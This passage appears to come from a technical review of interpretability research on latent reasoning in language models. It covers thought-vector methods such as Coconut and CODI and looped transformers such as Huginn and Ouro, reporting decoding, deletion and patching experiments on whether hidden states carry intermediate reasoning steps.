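Cui and colleagues tested more directly whether models use the vectors in four thought-vector methods. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised because training affects the vectors mainly through later text or a final state. They class SIM-CoT, which they combined with CODI, and CoLaR as strongly supervised. CoLaR trains each vector to match the average representation of several consecutive tokens, five in their experiments, so its vectors correspond to stretches of text rather than steps.

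After a model finished its hidden reasoning, the researchers added random noise to its thought vectors, about a hundred times as large as the vectors themselves, and let the model answer. In a model that wrote its steps, they did the same to a written token just before the answer. The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with two possible answers.

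| Method | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, with noise | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.03% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

On GSM8K, the strongly supervised methods lost more than 80% of their accuracy and the weakly supervised ones lost about half. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that strongly supervised models rely more on their vectors, but a large drop could also come from the noise disrupting the answer itself. With noise, the model that writes its steps scored far below the roughly 30% that a similar model gets by answering directly, so the noise must have done more than remove information.

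A score that stays high despite the noise is easier to interpret. SIM-CoT still solved 97.6% of the ProsQA puzzles, so its answers there barely depended on its thought vectors, even though training had paired each vector with a written step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results for Coconut and CODI on logic puzzles are consistent with this. Step supervision can evidently affect what a vector contains without making the answer depend on that vector.

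Cui and colleagues also propose that stronger supervision makes models rely more on their vectors but leaves less room for alternative solutions. They sampled 100 answers per GSM8K problem and counted the distinct ones. With GPT-2, the averages were 15.8 for the repaired Coconut, 13.6 for SIM-CoT, 13.0 for CODI and 3.2 for CoLaR.

That last figure is most of the evidence for the trade-off. SIM-CoT produced more variety than the weakly supervised CODI, as did CoLaR with the Llama model. The alternative solutions in LOTUS are further evidence that step targets don't necessarily remove variety. It is also unclear how useful the variety is. For most of the methods, at least one of the 100 answers was correct far more often than the model's single best answer was, but the most common answer was hardly more accurate than the single best one.

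A different change to training had a much clearer effect on ProsQA. Cui and colleagues mixed in examples from earlier stages and also trained Coconut in the early stages to predict only the next written step, without the later steps or the answer. This second change was meant to stop the model from learning to go directly from question to answer. With both changes, normal accuracy fell from 97.8% to 93.6%, and accuracy with noise fell to 4.4%. With either change alone, accuracy with noise stayed above 93%. The 4.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so here too the noise must have damaged the answer itself. But the model's answers now depended on its thought vectors, even though no training loss required a vector to decode to a step.

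## Reading looped models that were never taught to match steps

Looped transformers would not need step supervision if they organised their iterations into steps without it. Researchers have looked for such steps mainly in Huginn and Ouro, two language models trained to predict ordinary text without targets for intermediate results. They have found some intermediate results in the hidden states, but little sign that each iteration performs one step. Small models trained on chains of facts come closer to performing one step per iteration.

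### What the training rewards

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. It has a repeated block of four layers, with two layers before it and two after. The block starts from a random state and receives the encoded prompt at every iteration. During training, the number of iterations varied around an average of 32, and the loss was computed only on the output after the last iteration.

Ouro receives the prompt once and runs its whole stack four times, with 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion one. The output layer predicts the next token after every iteration, and Zhu and colleagues scored all four predictions in training. The main part of the loss for one token is

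Σ_{t=1}^{4} p(t) ℓ^(t),

where ℓ^(t) is the prediction error after iteration t. A small component called the exit gate supplies p(t), the probability of stopping there.

All four errors have the same target. If a text continues "(7+5)×2−4=" with 20, Ouro's loss favours 20 after every iteration, whereas RELAY's loss would favour a different step each time. Ouro's training therefore discourages the intermediate result 12 from ranking first at the answer's position. The 12 could still appear at an earlier position or in the middle of an iteration.

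### Looking for an intermediate result in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn problems such as (9+8)×2. They told it to return only the final answer, showed it four examples without steps, and ran it for 16 iterations. They then decoded the hidden states at the last prompt position with the ordinary vocabulary readout and with what they call the coda lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's two final layers.

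The two readouts often gave different results for the same state. In one example, the vocabulary readout of the block's fourth layer gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. At the first layer, the vocabulary readout gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues therefore relied on the vocabulary readout only at the third layer and on the coda lens only at the fourth.

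For the main test, Lu and colleagues chose 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly, with different single digits as the intermediate and final results. If the model solved 2×3+1 in steps, the 6 should rise in the ranking first, then the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final result usually ranked higher. In most examples, the two swapped places at around iteration 6. The researchers suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the answer using the intermediate result, but they did not test this. They conclude that there is little evidence of a latent chain of thought, but they do not rule one out.

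Huginn was a poor subject for this test because it solved only 19% of the 2,000 problems. It may have no reliable procedure for such sums, in which case there were no steps to find. Single-digit answers are also the easiest to guess or recall, so Huginn may have reached some of the 67 correct answers without computing an intermediate result.

The search also covered only the last position. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) finds that when an ordinary pretrained model answers a question requiring two facts, the intermediate fact appears at earlier words in the question. In 2×3+1, the 6 could similarly appear at the 3.

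Lu and colleagues also tested whether extra iterations could replace written steps on GSM8K. Without written steps, Huginn's accuracy rose from 3.11% with four iterations to 4.93% with 32, and stayed near that level up to 256. With written steps and 64 iterations, it was much higher, at 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under flexible scoring. According to *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, results in a public code repository show equally flat accuracy as iterations increase, and no visible intermediate values, for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version of Ouro trained further to write out its reasoning.

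### What another readout finds

A vocabulary readout can miss results that are not yet in the format of a final state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a readout that estimates the conversion. They measured how small changes to a state h affect the state h′ at a later layer, and averaged these effects over 1,000 passages to obtain a matrix

J = E[∂h′/∂h].

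They multiplied each state by J before applying the output layer. The conversion works only over short distances, so they computed separate matrices for different iterations.

One prompt was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of Ouro-2.6B, the first iteration decoded to words such as "boots" and "footwear". The second, third and fourth decoded to "Italy", which is not in the prompt. For 47+38, the state at the end of the second iteration already decoded to "eighty", but the answer did not settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

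The iterations do not each correspond to one reasoning step, although these examples look like steps. When Ouro was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranked first by the end of the first iteration. A person would first identify the country as France and then name its capital. Ouro either took both steps in one pass through its 48 layers or recalled Paris directly.

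Wang and Reid also asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the lira, and Huginn answered the euro. Wang and Reid counted the combinations of layer and position at which each word was prominent in the readout. In Ouro, the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four iterations, while the count for "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked in the second iteration and then fell. In Huginn, "Italy" and related words appeared at only five places in the whole computation. The near absence of this intermediate result would have helped a reader explain Huginn's mistake, though this is only one prompt.

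Huginn did better with "the country famous for sushi". Its capital, Tokyo, became readable by the second or third iteration and remained so through all 16, but the later iterations added no visible step.

### Ouro's changing answers

Finding Italy in a hidden state does not show that the model used it. When Zhu and colleagues introduced Ouro in October 2025, they claimed that its latent reasoning was more faithful than a written chain of thought. They call reasoning faithful if it follows a correct procedure and is causally coupled to the answer, so that changing an intermediate state should change the final prediction to match.

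They also argue that since training applies the output layer after every iteration, decoding the state there gives "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents". This is reasonable if "represents" refers to the token the model would produce if it stopped there. But a provisional answer is different from an intermediate result. A loop could hold provisional answers of 18, 22 and 20 to (7+5)×2−4, and a reader would learn nothing about how it reached them.

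Zhu and colleagues wrote that they could not manipulate the latent process, so they tested faithfulness indirectly. They asked Ouro-1.4B whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. Many pairs were ambiguous. In one, the first question was about preparing for the "Union Public Service Commission" and the second was about preparing for "civil service". They reasoned that if a model merely rationalises an answer it already has, the answer should stay the same as the reasoning continues.

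Ouro's answers changed a great deal between iterations. The second and third iterations agreed on 551 pairs, and the second and fourth on only 361. Probes on the hidden states within an iteration could predict that iteration's answer, but probes on the state at the end of the previous iteration could not reliably predict it. By contrast, a probe predicted the eventual answer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning, with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Ouro's disagreement between iterations is what a faithful latent process should show.

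The results show that later iterations affect the answer, but not that they use what a reader can decode from earlier ones. A loop would also give different answers at different iterations if it discarded its previous answer and started again, or if it made random errors each time. High agreement between iterations would not have shown a lack of use either, because a model could use an earlier result without changing it.

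The figure of 361 is also surprisingly low, since two random series of yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. A general shift towards one answer could explain this. If the second iteration answered "yes" to 90% of the pairs and the fourth to 30%, they would agree on about 34% even if the answers were otherwise unrelated. The agreement counts are not enough to tell such a shift from reconsideration of individual pairs.

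*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) shows that a change of answer can mean little. Luo and Yu tracked Huginn's answers to 128 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The table compares the model's answers after 4 and 32 iterations.

| Change of answer | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to correct | 24 | 23 |
| Correct to wrong | 7 | 27 |
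| One wrong answer to another | 30 | 51 |
| No change, correct | 20 | 4 |
| No change, wrong | 47 | 23 |

On ARC-Challenge, Huginn changed its answer to 101 questions and ended with four fewer correct. On MMLU the changes helped, but nearly half of them replaced one wrong answer with another. Huginn's final score on ARC-Challenge was no better than guessing among four options. It did better on a smaller set of questions when Luo and Yu scored the text of each option instead of its letter.

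### Changing the states directly

Wang and Reid later carried out the kind of intervention that Zhu and colleagues had thought impossible. In 192 trials, they replaced an intermediate concept in Ouro's hidden states with another of the same kind. If the question is about Italy's currency, for instance, replacing Italy with Japan should change the answer to the yen.

| Iterations in which they replaced the concept | Answers that changed as expected |
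|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

The model uses the concept to some extent, since replacing it often changes the answer in the right way. But the effect of editing only the second iteration often faded. In failed trials, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that iteration and fell to rank 44 by the fourth iteration, while the original answer returned to first place. Later iterations had worked out the original answer again. Ouro receives the prompt only once, so its hidden states must have kept enough of the question to do this.

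In a related test, Wang and Reid removed a concept without replacing it. Removing it from the second iteration alone changed none of 42 correct answers. Removing the ten readable directions that best accounted for the state left only six answers correct, while removing the directions of ten random words left at least 87% of answers intact. The second iteration therefore passes on information that the answers depend on, but a single decoded word, such as "Italy", leaves out much of it.

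Huginn recomputes its answers even more thoroughly. Wang and Reid started Huginn on one prompt, then partway through replaced the encoded prompt with that of another prompt that differed by one word. The final answer matched the second prompt in all 30 tests, even when the switch came after most of the 16 iterations. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one ranked close to first within about four.

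For these prompts, about four iterations are enough to redo the whole calculation, so the 16 iterations cannot be 16 steps that each depend on the one before. The test used only three pairs of prompts, and a problem with a long chain of operations might behave differently. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a loop that stores its first result, adds a second, and so on.

### When the next token settles

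Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight models on mathematics, arithmetic and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. For each generated token, they found the first iteration after which the top-ranked token never changed. The table gives their results on the MATH problems.

| Model | Layers in the block | Iterations run | Tokens settled at iteration 1 | Iteration by which 90% had settled |
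|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 6 | 82% | 3 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 24 | 6 | 83% | 2 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 6 | 89% | 2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 48 | 6 | 90% | 2 |
| Parcae | 8 | 8 | 90% | 2 |
| Rec-OLMo | 6 | 16 | 88% | 2 |
| LoopUS | 25 | 20 | 34% | 2 |
| Huginn | 4 | 16 | 42% | 8 |

Averaged over all four sets of prompts, 76% to 89% of tokens settled at the first iteration in six of the models. In LoopUS, almost all tokens settled at the second. Huginn was the only model whose tokens settled gradually, with 33% settled after one iteration and 90% after eight to eleven. Huginn's small block may partly explain this, but Rec-OLMo's block is only slightly larger and its tokens settled much sooner.

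In the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top token had stopped changing. Later iterations mostly raised that token's probability.

The top token changed about as many times on hard problems as on easy ones. The average number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of the five levels in MATH. Huginn was a partial exception on arithmetic, where this average rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the operands grew from one digit to three.

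These results are evidence against one simple kind of match, in which the top token at a single position changes at every iteration, for example from 12 to 24 to 20. In seven of the eight models, the top token changed less than once per generated token on average.

These results do not rule out multi-step computation. One iteration of Ouro has as many layers as many complete language models, which leaves room for several operations before the first readout. Intermediate results can also be in the hidden state without ever ranking first in a readout. Most tokens in a solution also require little calculation. In "so she has 12×2=24 apples", only the 24 is the result of an operation. If one token in ten were the result of an operation, all of those tokens could settle late while the other 90% settled at once.

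Models also tend to write out their solutions to mathematics problems, so a harder problem may need more tokens but no more computation per token. Wang and Reid's prompts required Ouro to answer immediately, which may be why they found that harder questions took more iterations.

Olszowiec and colleagues separately measured how well each iteration predicted the next token of the prompt, which they call reading. The base Ouro models read best at the third or fourth iteration. On most sets of prompts, the Thinking versions read best at the first or second iteration and then got worse. In the larger Thinking model, the last iteration changed 3.9% of the first iteration's predictions from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong. These results may have little bearing on reasoning, since developers train such models to write solutions, and predicting the wording of a question is a different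 task. But they do show that later iterations don't always improve on earlier ones.

### What an iteration resembles

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that an iteration often resembles a complete pass through an ordinary model. In an ordinary transformer, the way attention spreads over the text changes from the early layers to the late ones. Ouro and several other looped models go through a similar sequence in every iteration. Huginn also repeats a sequence, but it doesn't match that of any ordinary model they compared. Olszowiec and colleagues likewise found that attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, kept their roles from one iteration to the next.

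An iteration like this seems more like a new attempt at the answer than one line of a solution. The evidence is indirect, because the spread of attention does not show which numbers or facts a layer combines. A block could also keep the same attention pattern while applying the same operation to new intermediate results.

A second finding fits less well with the idea of a sequence of steps. Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 iterations on GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its final state. In Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama, each layer quickly settled into its own stable state, so the loop repeated the same cycle. Once this happens, further iterations cannot produce new results. Shapiro's loop, by contrast, kept moving along the chain. Ouro did not stabilise, but it did not make useful progress either, as its reading accuracy fell beyond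 four iterations.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, looked instead for signs of whether the model's answer would be correct. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model with extra reinforcement learning. On logic puzzles, Kirin applied a probe to the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of written reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. The probe scored 0.758, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's confidence in its tokens scored 0.515. Some of the probe's advantage over chance came from detecting which questions were hard. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe still gave the correct one a higher score 74% of the time.

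A second experiment is more informative about steps. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers. At layer 8, the probe chose correctly 40% of the time in the first iteration, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% by chance. A probe trained on the last iteration also worked nearly as well on the first iteration as a probe trained on the first. The same information apparently became clearer with each iteration, which fits gradual refinement better than a series of different steps.

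Kirin stresses that the experiments do not show that the model uses this information. Pushing the hidden states in the directions that the probes found never improved the model's answers. A language model that read only the text of the first 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe did, so much of the signal was already visible in the writing.

### Small models with a known number of steps

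With Huginn and Ouro, nobody knows how many steps a given answer should take. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* by training small looped models on invented facts. A two-hop question resembles "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", where the model must find John Lennon, then Yoko Ono. The model produces the final name immediately, and training scores only that name. The loop has four layers and receives the question once.

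Kohli and colleagues kept some facts out of every two-hop training question to see whether the models could combine them. An ordinary transformer never could, while a looped model with two iterations learned to only after very long training. At first the looped model memorised the training answers, and the vocabulary readout showed no reliable intermediate name. Later, without any step supervision, the intermediate name became readable at the first relation ("performer"), followed by the final name at the second relation ("spouse").

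They also tested whether the model uses the hidden state at the first relation. They corrupted the first half of a question and then restored the original state there, one layer at a time. Restoring it at any layer of the first iteration helped recover the correct answer. An ordinary eight-layer model found the intermediate name for the unfamiliar facts, but only at layer 7 or later, too late to look up the second fact. The looped model did not have this problem because its second iteration uses the same weights as its first and can look up the same facts.

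This is the best evidence in an unsupervised loop for something close to one hop per iteration. It covers order and content, and to some extent use. The intervention restored the whole state at one position, so it does not show that the readable name was the part of the state that mattered.

The one-to-one match between hops and iterations disappears with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues added one hop at a time to the training questions until a model could no longer reach 95% accuracy. Models with six, seven and eight iterations learned chains of up to 13, 16 and 16 hops, or about two hops per iteration. At that rate, the eighth hop would not line up with the eighth iteration.

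After training, extra iterations let the eight-iteration model solve chains of up to 24 hops. So the loop had learned an operation it could repeat, though one repetition did not equal one hop. Too many iterations made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

Other experiments suggest that even two hops are hard to learn reliably without step targets. *DiscoLoop* (2026) gives a looped model exactly two iterations to answer two-hop questions. Each iteration was expected to retrieve one fact, but the model's accuracy on new combinations remained well short of perfect. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for a looped model, and notes that earlier researchers had reached nearly 100% by training a model to write the intermediate name.

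Kohli and colleagues found that models could answer questions in their first set of long chains without following the whole chain. Models trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80, and the researchers nearly concluded that the models could resolve many hops in a single layer. To check, they took a 60-hop question and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from another question. Only replacing the states near the end had much effect. The last few relations in that data nearly determined the answer, and the models had learned to ignore the rest. The researchers then rebuilt the data so that each relation paired every entity with a different one, so a model had to follow the whole chain to find the answer.

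## Decoding and altering hidden thought vectors

Thought vectors should be easier to pair with written steps than the iterations of Huginn or Ouro, because Coconut and CODI learn to produce them from written solutions. Coconut replaces written steps with vectors in stages, and CODI learns to match the hidden state produced by a written chain. In most experiments, both models use six vectors per problem. Researchers have decoded, deleted and edited these vectors, and moved them between problems. The vectors often contain intermediate results that affect the answer to arithmetic problems, but the models can solve logic puzzles almost as well without them.

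### How many vectors a model needs

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models' answers depend on their vectors. They ended the hidden reasoning after zero to five vectors and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. For models that write their steps, they removed whole steps instead. The table shows how much of its reasoning each model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing. PrOntoQA, like ProsQA, is a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Llama refers to the one-billion-parameter version.

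| Model | GSM8K | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written steps | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama, written steps | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama, Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

They also replaced every vector with the average vector for its position, which removes any information specific to the problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On GSM8K it fell by 25.0 to 31.5 points in three of the models, but by only 5.8 points in the Llama version of Coconut.

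On ProsQA, Coconut with GPT-2 nevertheless solved 98.0% of the puzzles, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer directly. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer directly, write out steps or use thought vectors, depending on a marker in the input. The GPT-2 model trained with Coconut's vectors solved 94.2% of the puzzles with or without using them. Coconut's advantage therefore seems to come from training on worked solutions.

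The vectors also helped these combined models little on arithmetic. The same GPT-2 model scored 22.1% with Coconut's vectors, 22.4% without them and 41.3% with written steps. Compared with direct answering, CODI's vectors raised GPT-2's score by 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by 2.4. A model trained only with vectors may depend on them even if it could have learned to do as well without them.

PrOntoQA also has a shortcut. A model can solve every puzzle by choosing, at each fork, the category that leads to the most others, which it can find by counting how often the prompt mentions each name. Good scores on PrOntoQA are therefore poor evidence of step-by-step reasoning in any form.

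### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for written steps only in the arithmetic models. They applied the vocabulary readout to each vector and kept the top ten tokens. They searched backwards from the last step of a reference solution, requiring each step's input numbers to appear before its result.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference steps are 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. The GPT-2 version of Coconut produced these readouts:

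| Position | Relevant numbers near the top |
|---|---|
| Vector 1 | 3 and 10 |
| Vector 2 | 30, in first place |
| Vector 3 | none |
| Vector 4 | 5 and 8 |
| Vector 5 | 40, in first place |
| Vector 6 | 30 |
| State after vector 6 | 70, in first place |

The whole solution appears in a sensible order, and the 30 returns just before the addition that uses it. But the three results don't occupy three consecutive vectors, and the last appears only after the vectors end.

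For this model, the search found the original reference chain in 54% of correct answers. The figure rose to 65% when the researchers added other valid solutions, and to 93% when the search could also take numbers from the question instead of finding them in a vector. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with numbers from the question and 8% to 17% without them. Their vectors mostly contain the results of calculations rather than the numbers that go into them.

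As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five chains taken from other problems and found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. Ten tokens per vector are therefore not enough to find almost anything. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because a chain from another problem will usually contain numbers that are not in the question. Wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers would have been a harder test.

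Longer solutions were found less often. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. Some misses reflect limits of the method. In one problem, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 and then adds 46, but the model apparently added all three numbers at once, so the search for 76 failed.

The search also found a reference chain in 24% to 36% of wrong answers. One question asks how much money Bailey started with if she ended with $100 after receiving $5 a week for eight weeks. The readout contained the correct answer, 60, but ranked 140 higher, and the model answered 140. That would be correct if Bailey had lost $5 a week instead.

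### Finding steps without a reference solution

Someone reading a model's reasoning usually has no reference solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's forward method instead takes the top-ranked whole number at each vector and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the prompt and checks whether the decoded number changes as it would under each calculation.

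In the researchers' example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. One of CODI's vectors decoded to 17, which could be 22−5 or 5+22−10. Changing the 22 to 23 did not distinguish the formulas, since both then give 18. When the researchers changed the 5 to 6, the vector decoded to 16, which matches the subtraction (22−6) but not the other formula (6+22−10=18). The subtraction passed all three checks, and the other formula passed one. The method then found 22+17=39 and 39×10=390.

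On 460 suitable problems, the method found a complete chain for 93% of the correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut when each step had to pass at least one of three checks. The rate fell to 84% when each step had to pass at least two checks and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% figure is too high, because the wrong formula for Izzy's medals would also have passed. Requiring all three checks may give too low a figure, because a model can change how it calculates the answer when a number in the problem changes. The method found complete chains for wrong answers much less often, with rates up to 62 percentage points lower.

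Dilgren and Wiegreffe state that neither method proves that the model uses the chains. Editing the prompt changes everything the model computes from it, so the chains would change even if the model didn't use them. They also suspect that the vectors are readable partly because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and that models that learned latent reasoning from ordinary text might be harder to decode.

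### What happens in longer calculations

Word problems often have several valid solutions, which makes a missing step hard to interpret. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave CODI a calculation that has a fixed order. The model receives a list of numbers x_1, x_2, … and computes

s_1 = x_1, and s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50).

With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the middle result is 3×4+1=13, and the answer is 13×5+1=66, which wraps round to 16.

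On problems of this length, a small three-layer CODI model did compute the middle result. The vocabulary readout gave that result an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at the six vectors. The model retrieved the last input directly from the prompt at the answer position and carried out the final operation there, so no vector corresponds to the final step.

Liang and Pan confirmed this by changing one input and then restoring the original hidden state at a single position. When they changed the second input, restoring the state at the marker before the vectors recovered full accuracy. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80%, and restoring the second recovered about 70%. Restoring the later vectors recovered nothing, although the middle result was readable in them too. When they changed the last input, restoring the vectors had no effect, but restoring the state at the answer position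 recovered full accuracy.

In another test, accuracy fell to 3.8% when the answer position could not attend to the vectors or the markers around them. Access to any one of the first four vectors restored most of the accuracy. The model evidently keeps several usable copies of the same result, so changing a single vector can understate how much the answer depends on what the vectors contain.

With three operations, both intermediate results appeared. With four or more, usually only the last one or two appeared, and this was still true with 31 operations. Giving the model up to 20 vectors did not produce a longer sequence of readable steps.

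Liang and Pan argue that the model can often ignore the early part of a long calculation. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses information about the previous value, so the answer often depends mainly on the last few inputs. With a prime modulus such as 41, no input causes this loss. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the late results disappeared from the readout.

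The same pattern appeared in a task without arithmetic, in which each operation looks up the next state in a table. Late results stayed readable when some tables mapped different states to the same next state, but became unreadable in long problems when no table did. This supports the paper's explanation, though both tasks are artificial and the models are small. The pattern also means that CODI came closest to a one-to-one match on the shortest problems, where such a match is least useful to a reader.

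### Deleting and transplanting vectors

The simplest intervention is to delete a vector. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of the six vectors to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how many answers changed. On GSM8K, the share of changed answers reached 10% to 20% or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's, and larger base models were less sensitive.

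The effect varied from vector to vector and often peaked in the middle of the sequence. These figures count answers that changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so they measure sensitivity to the deletion rather than loss of accuracy. They may understate that sensitivity because another vector can hold a copy of what the deleted one contained, as Liang and Pan's results suggest.

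Li and colleagues also traced where the effect of a deletion went. They made the model answer early, after vector s, and measured how far deleting an earlier vector t had shifted its predictions:

W_{t,s} = average of KL(p_s ‖ p_s^{(t)}).

Here p_s is the model's normal set of probabilities for the tokens of the correct answer, p_s^{(t)} is the set after the deletion, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In models that write their steps, at least 60% of the total influence went from one step to the next. In Coconut and CODI, much more of the influence skipped over steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early vector straight to the last.

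Skipping is not a fault in itself. In Carmen's problem, the 30 minutes of crosswords are needed only for the final sum, not to calculate the 40 minutes of sudoku. But skipping makes it harder to treat the vectors as a chain in which each is computed from the one before.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) includes control models, which most decoding studies lack. One control went through Coconut's training stages but had fixed, learned tokens in place of the thought vectors, so it never fed a hidden state back as input. Another was a Coconut model that kept seeing examples from other stages of training, much like the version that Cui and colleagues repaired. All the models were based on GPT-2. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers removed the vectors or tokens.

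| Model | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, removed | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

One model got better at arithmetic without its vectors, possibly because mixed training had kept its ability to write out the steps and it did so when the vectors were missing. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained only to write out the steps.

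The control with fixed tokens casts doubt on reading reasoning from a vocabulary readout. Its hidden states matched the reference intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although it solved far fewer problems. In every model, the match between the t-th hidden state and the t-th written step became much weaker at later steps. Aswal and colleagues conclude that such patterns are not specific to latent reasoning and cannot establish how a model works. However, the control does not show that CODI's intermediate results are useless, because a model with fixed tokens can still compute intermediate results in its layers, and the control's score fell five points when the tokens were removed.

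To see what the vectors can do when they are present, the researchers ran a model on one problem and copied its hidden states into a run on another problem with a different answer. They scored the effect as

1 − KL_patched / KL_unpatched,

where each KL compares the model's output with its output on the first problem. A score of 1 means that the copied states fully restored the first output. On ProsQA, copying the thought vectors scored close to zero. On GSM8K, copying a single vector had a small effect, but copying all six together restored more of the first output than copying the prompt's hidden states did in both Coconut models and CODI.

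They also looked for the directions within each vector that had the most effect on the model's error. If B holds those directions and h is the vector, the edit was

h ← h + (α − 1)BBᵀh.

Setting α to 0 deletes that part of the vector, and a larger α amplifies it. Deleting it reduced arithmetic accuracy in all four models, while deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. On ProsQA, deleting it was harmless, but strongly amplifying it changed many more answers in Coconut and the fixed-token model than amplifying random directions did.

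Aswal and colleagues infer that models use the vectors to varying degrees, and that even vectors a model can do without still have some influence on it. But they amplified vectors by factors of up to 100, and a vector that can change an answer when greatly amplified may have little effect at its normal size. Their other finding on ProsQA also suggests that the vectors play a limited role. In every model except Coconut with mixed stages, each vector was nearly a copy of the one before, so the vectors are unlikely to represent a sequence of steps.

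### Pushing a vector towards an answer

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reached the most favourable conclusions. They studied larger versions of Coconut and CODI, with three and eight billion parameters, and described the vectors as compressed but faithful encodings of reasoning steps.

Part of their evidence is that a simple linear map could bring the vectors close to the hidden states of a model writing the same step, raising the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. The vocabulary readout also gave the right token 38% of the time. But both sets of hidden states come from the same question, so the map may partly have learned to recognise the question instead of the step.

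They then removed, edited and transplanted the vectors.

| Change to the vectors | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one linked to an answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early vector in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace all of them with those from another problem | 2.5% |

Chang and colleagues call the early vectors causal hubs, meaning that they have an outsized effect on the answer. Keeping the first vector prevented only about a fifth of the changes, which is weak support for that claim, though Liang and Pan found better evidence in their small model. The edits to an early vector show that it can influence the answer, but not that it normally carries a particular step, because the researchers chose the direction by its effect on the answer rather than its meaning.

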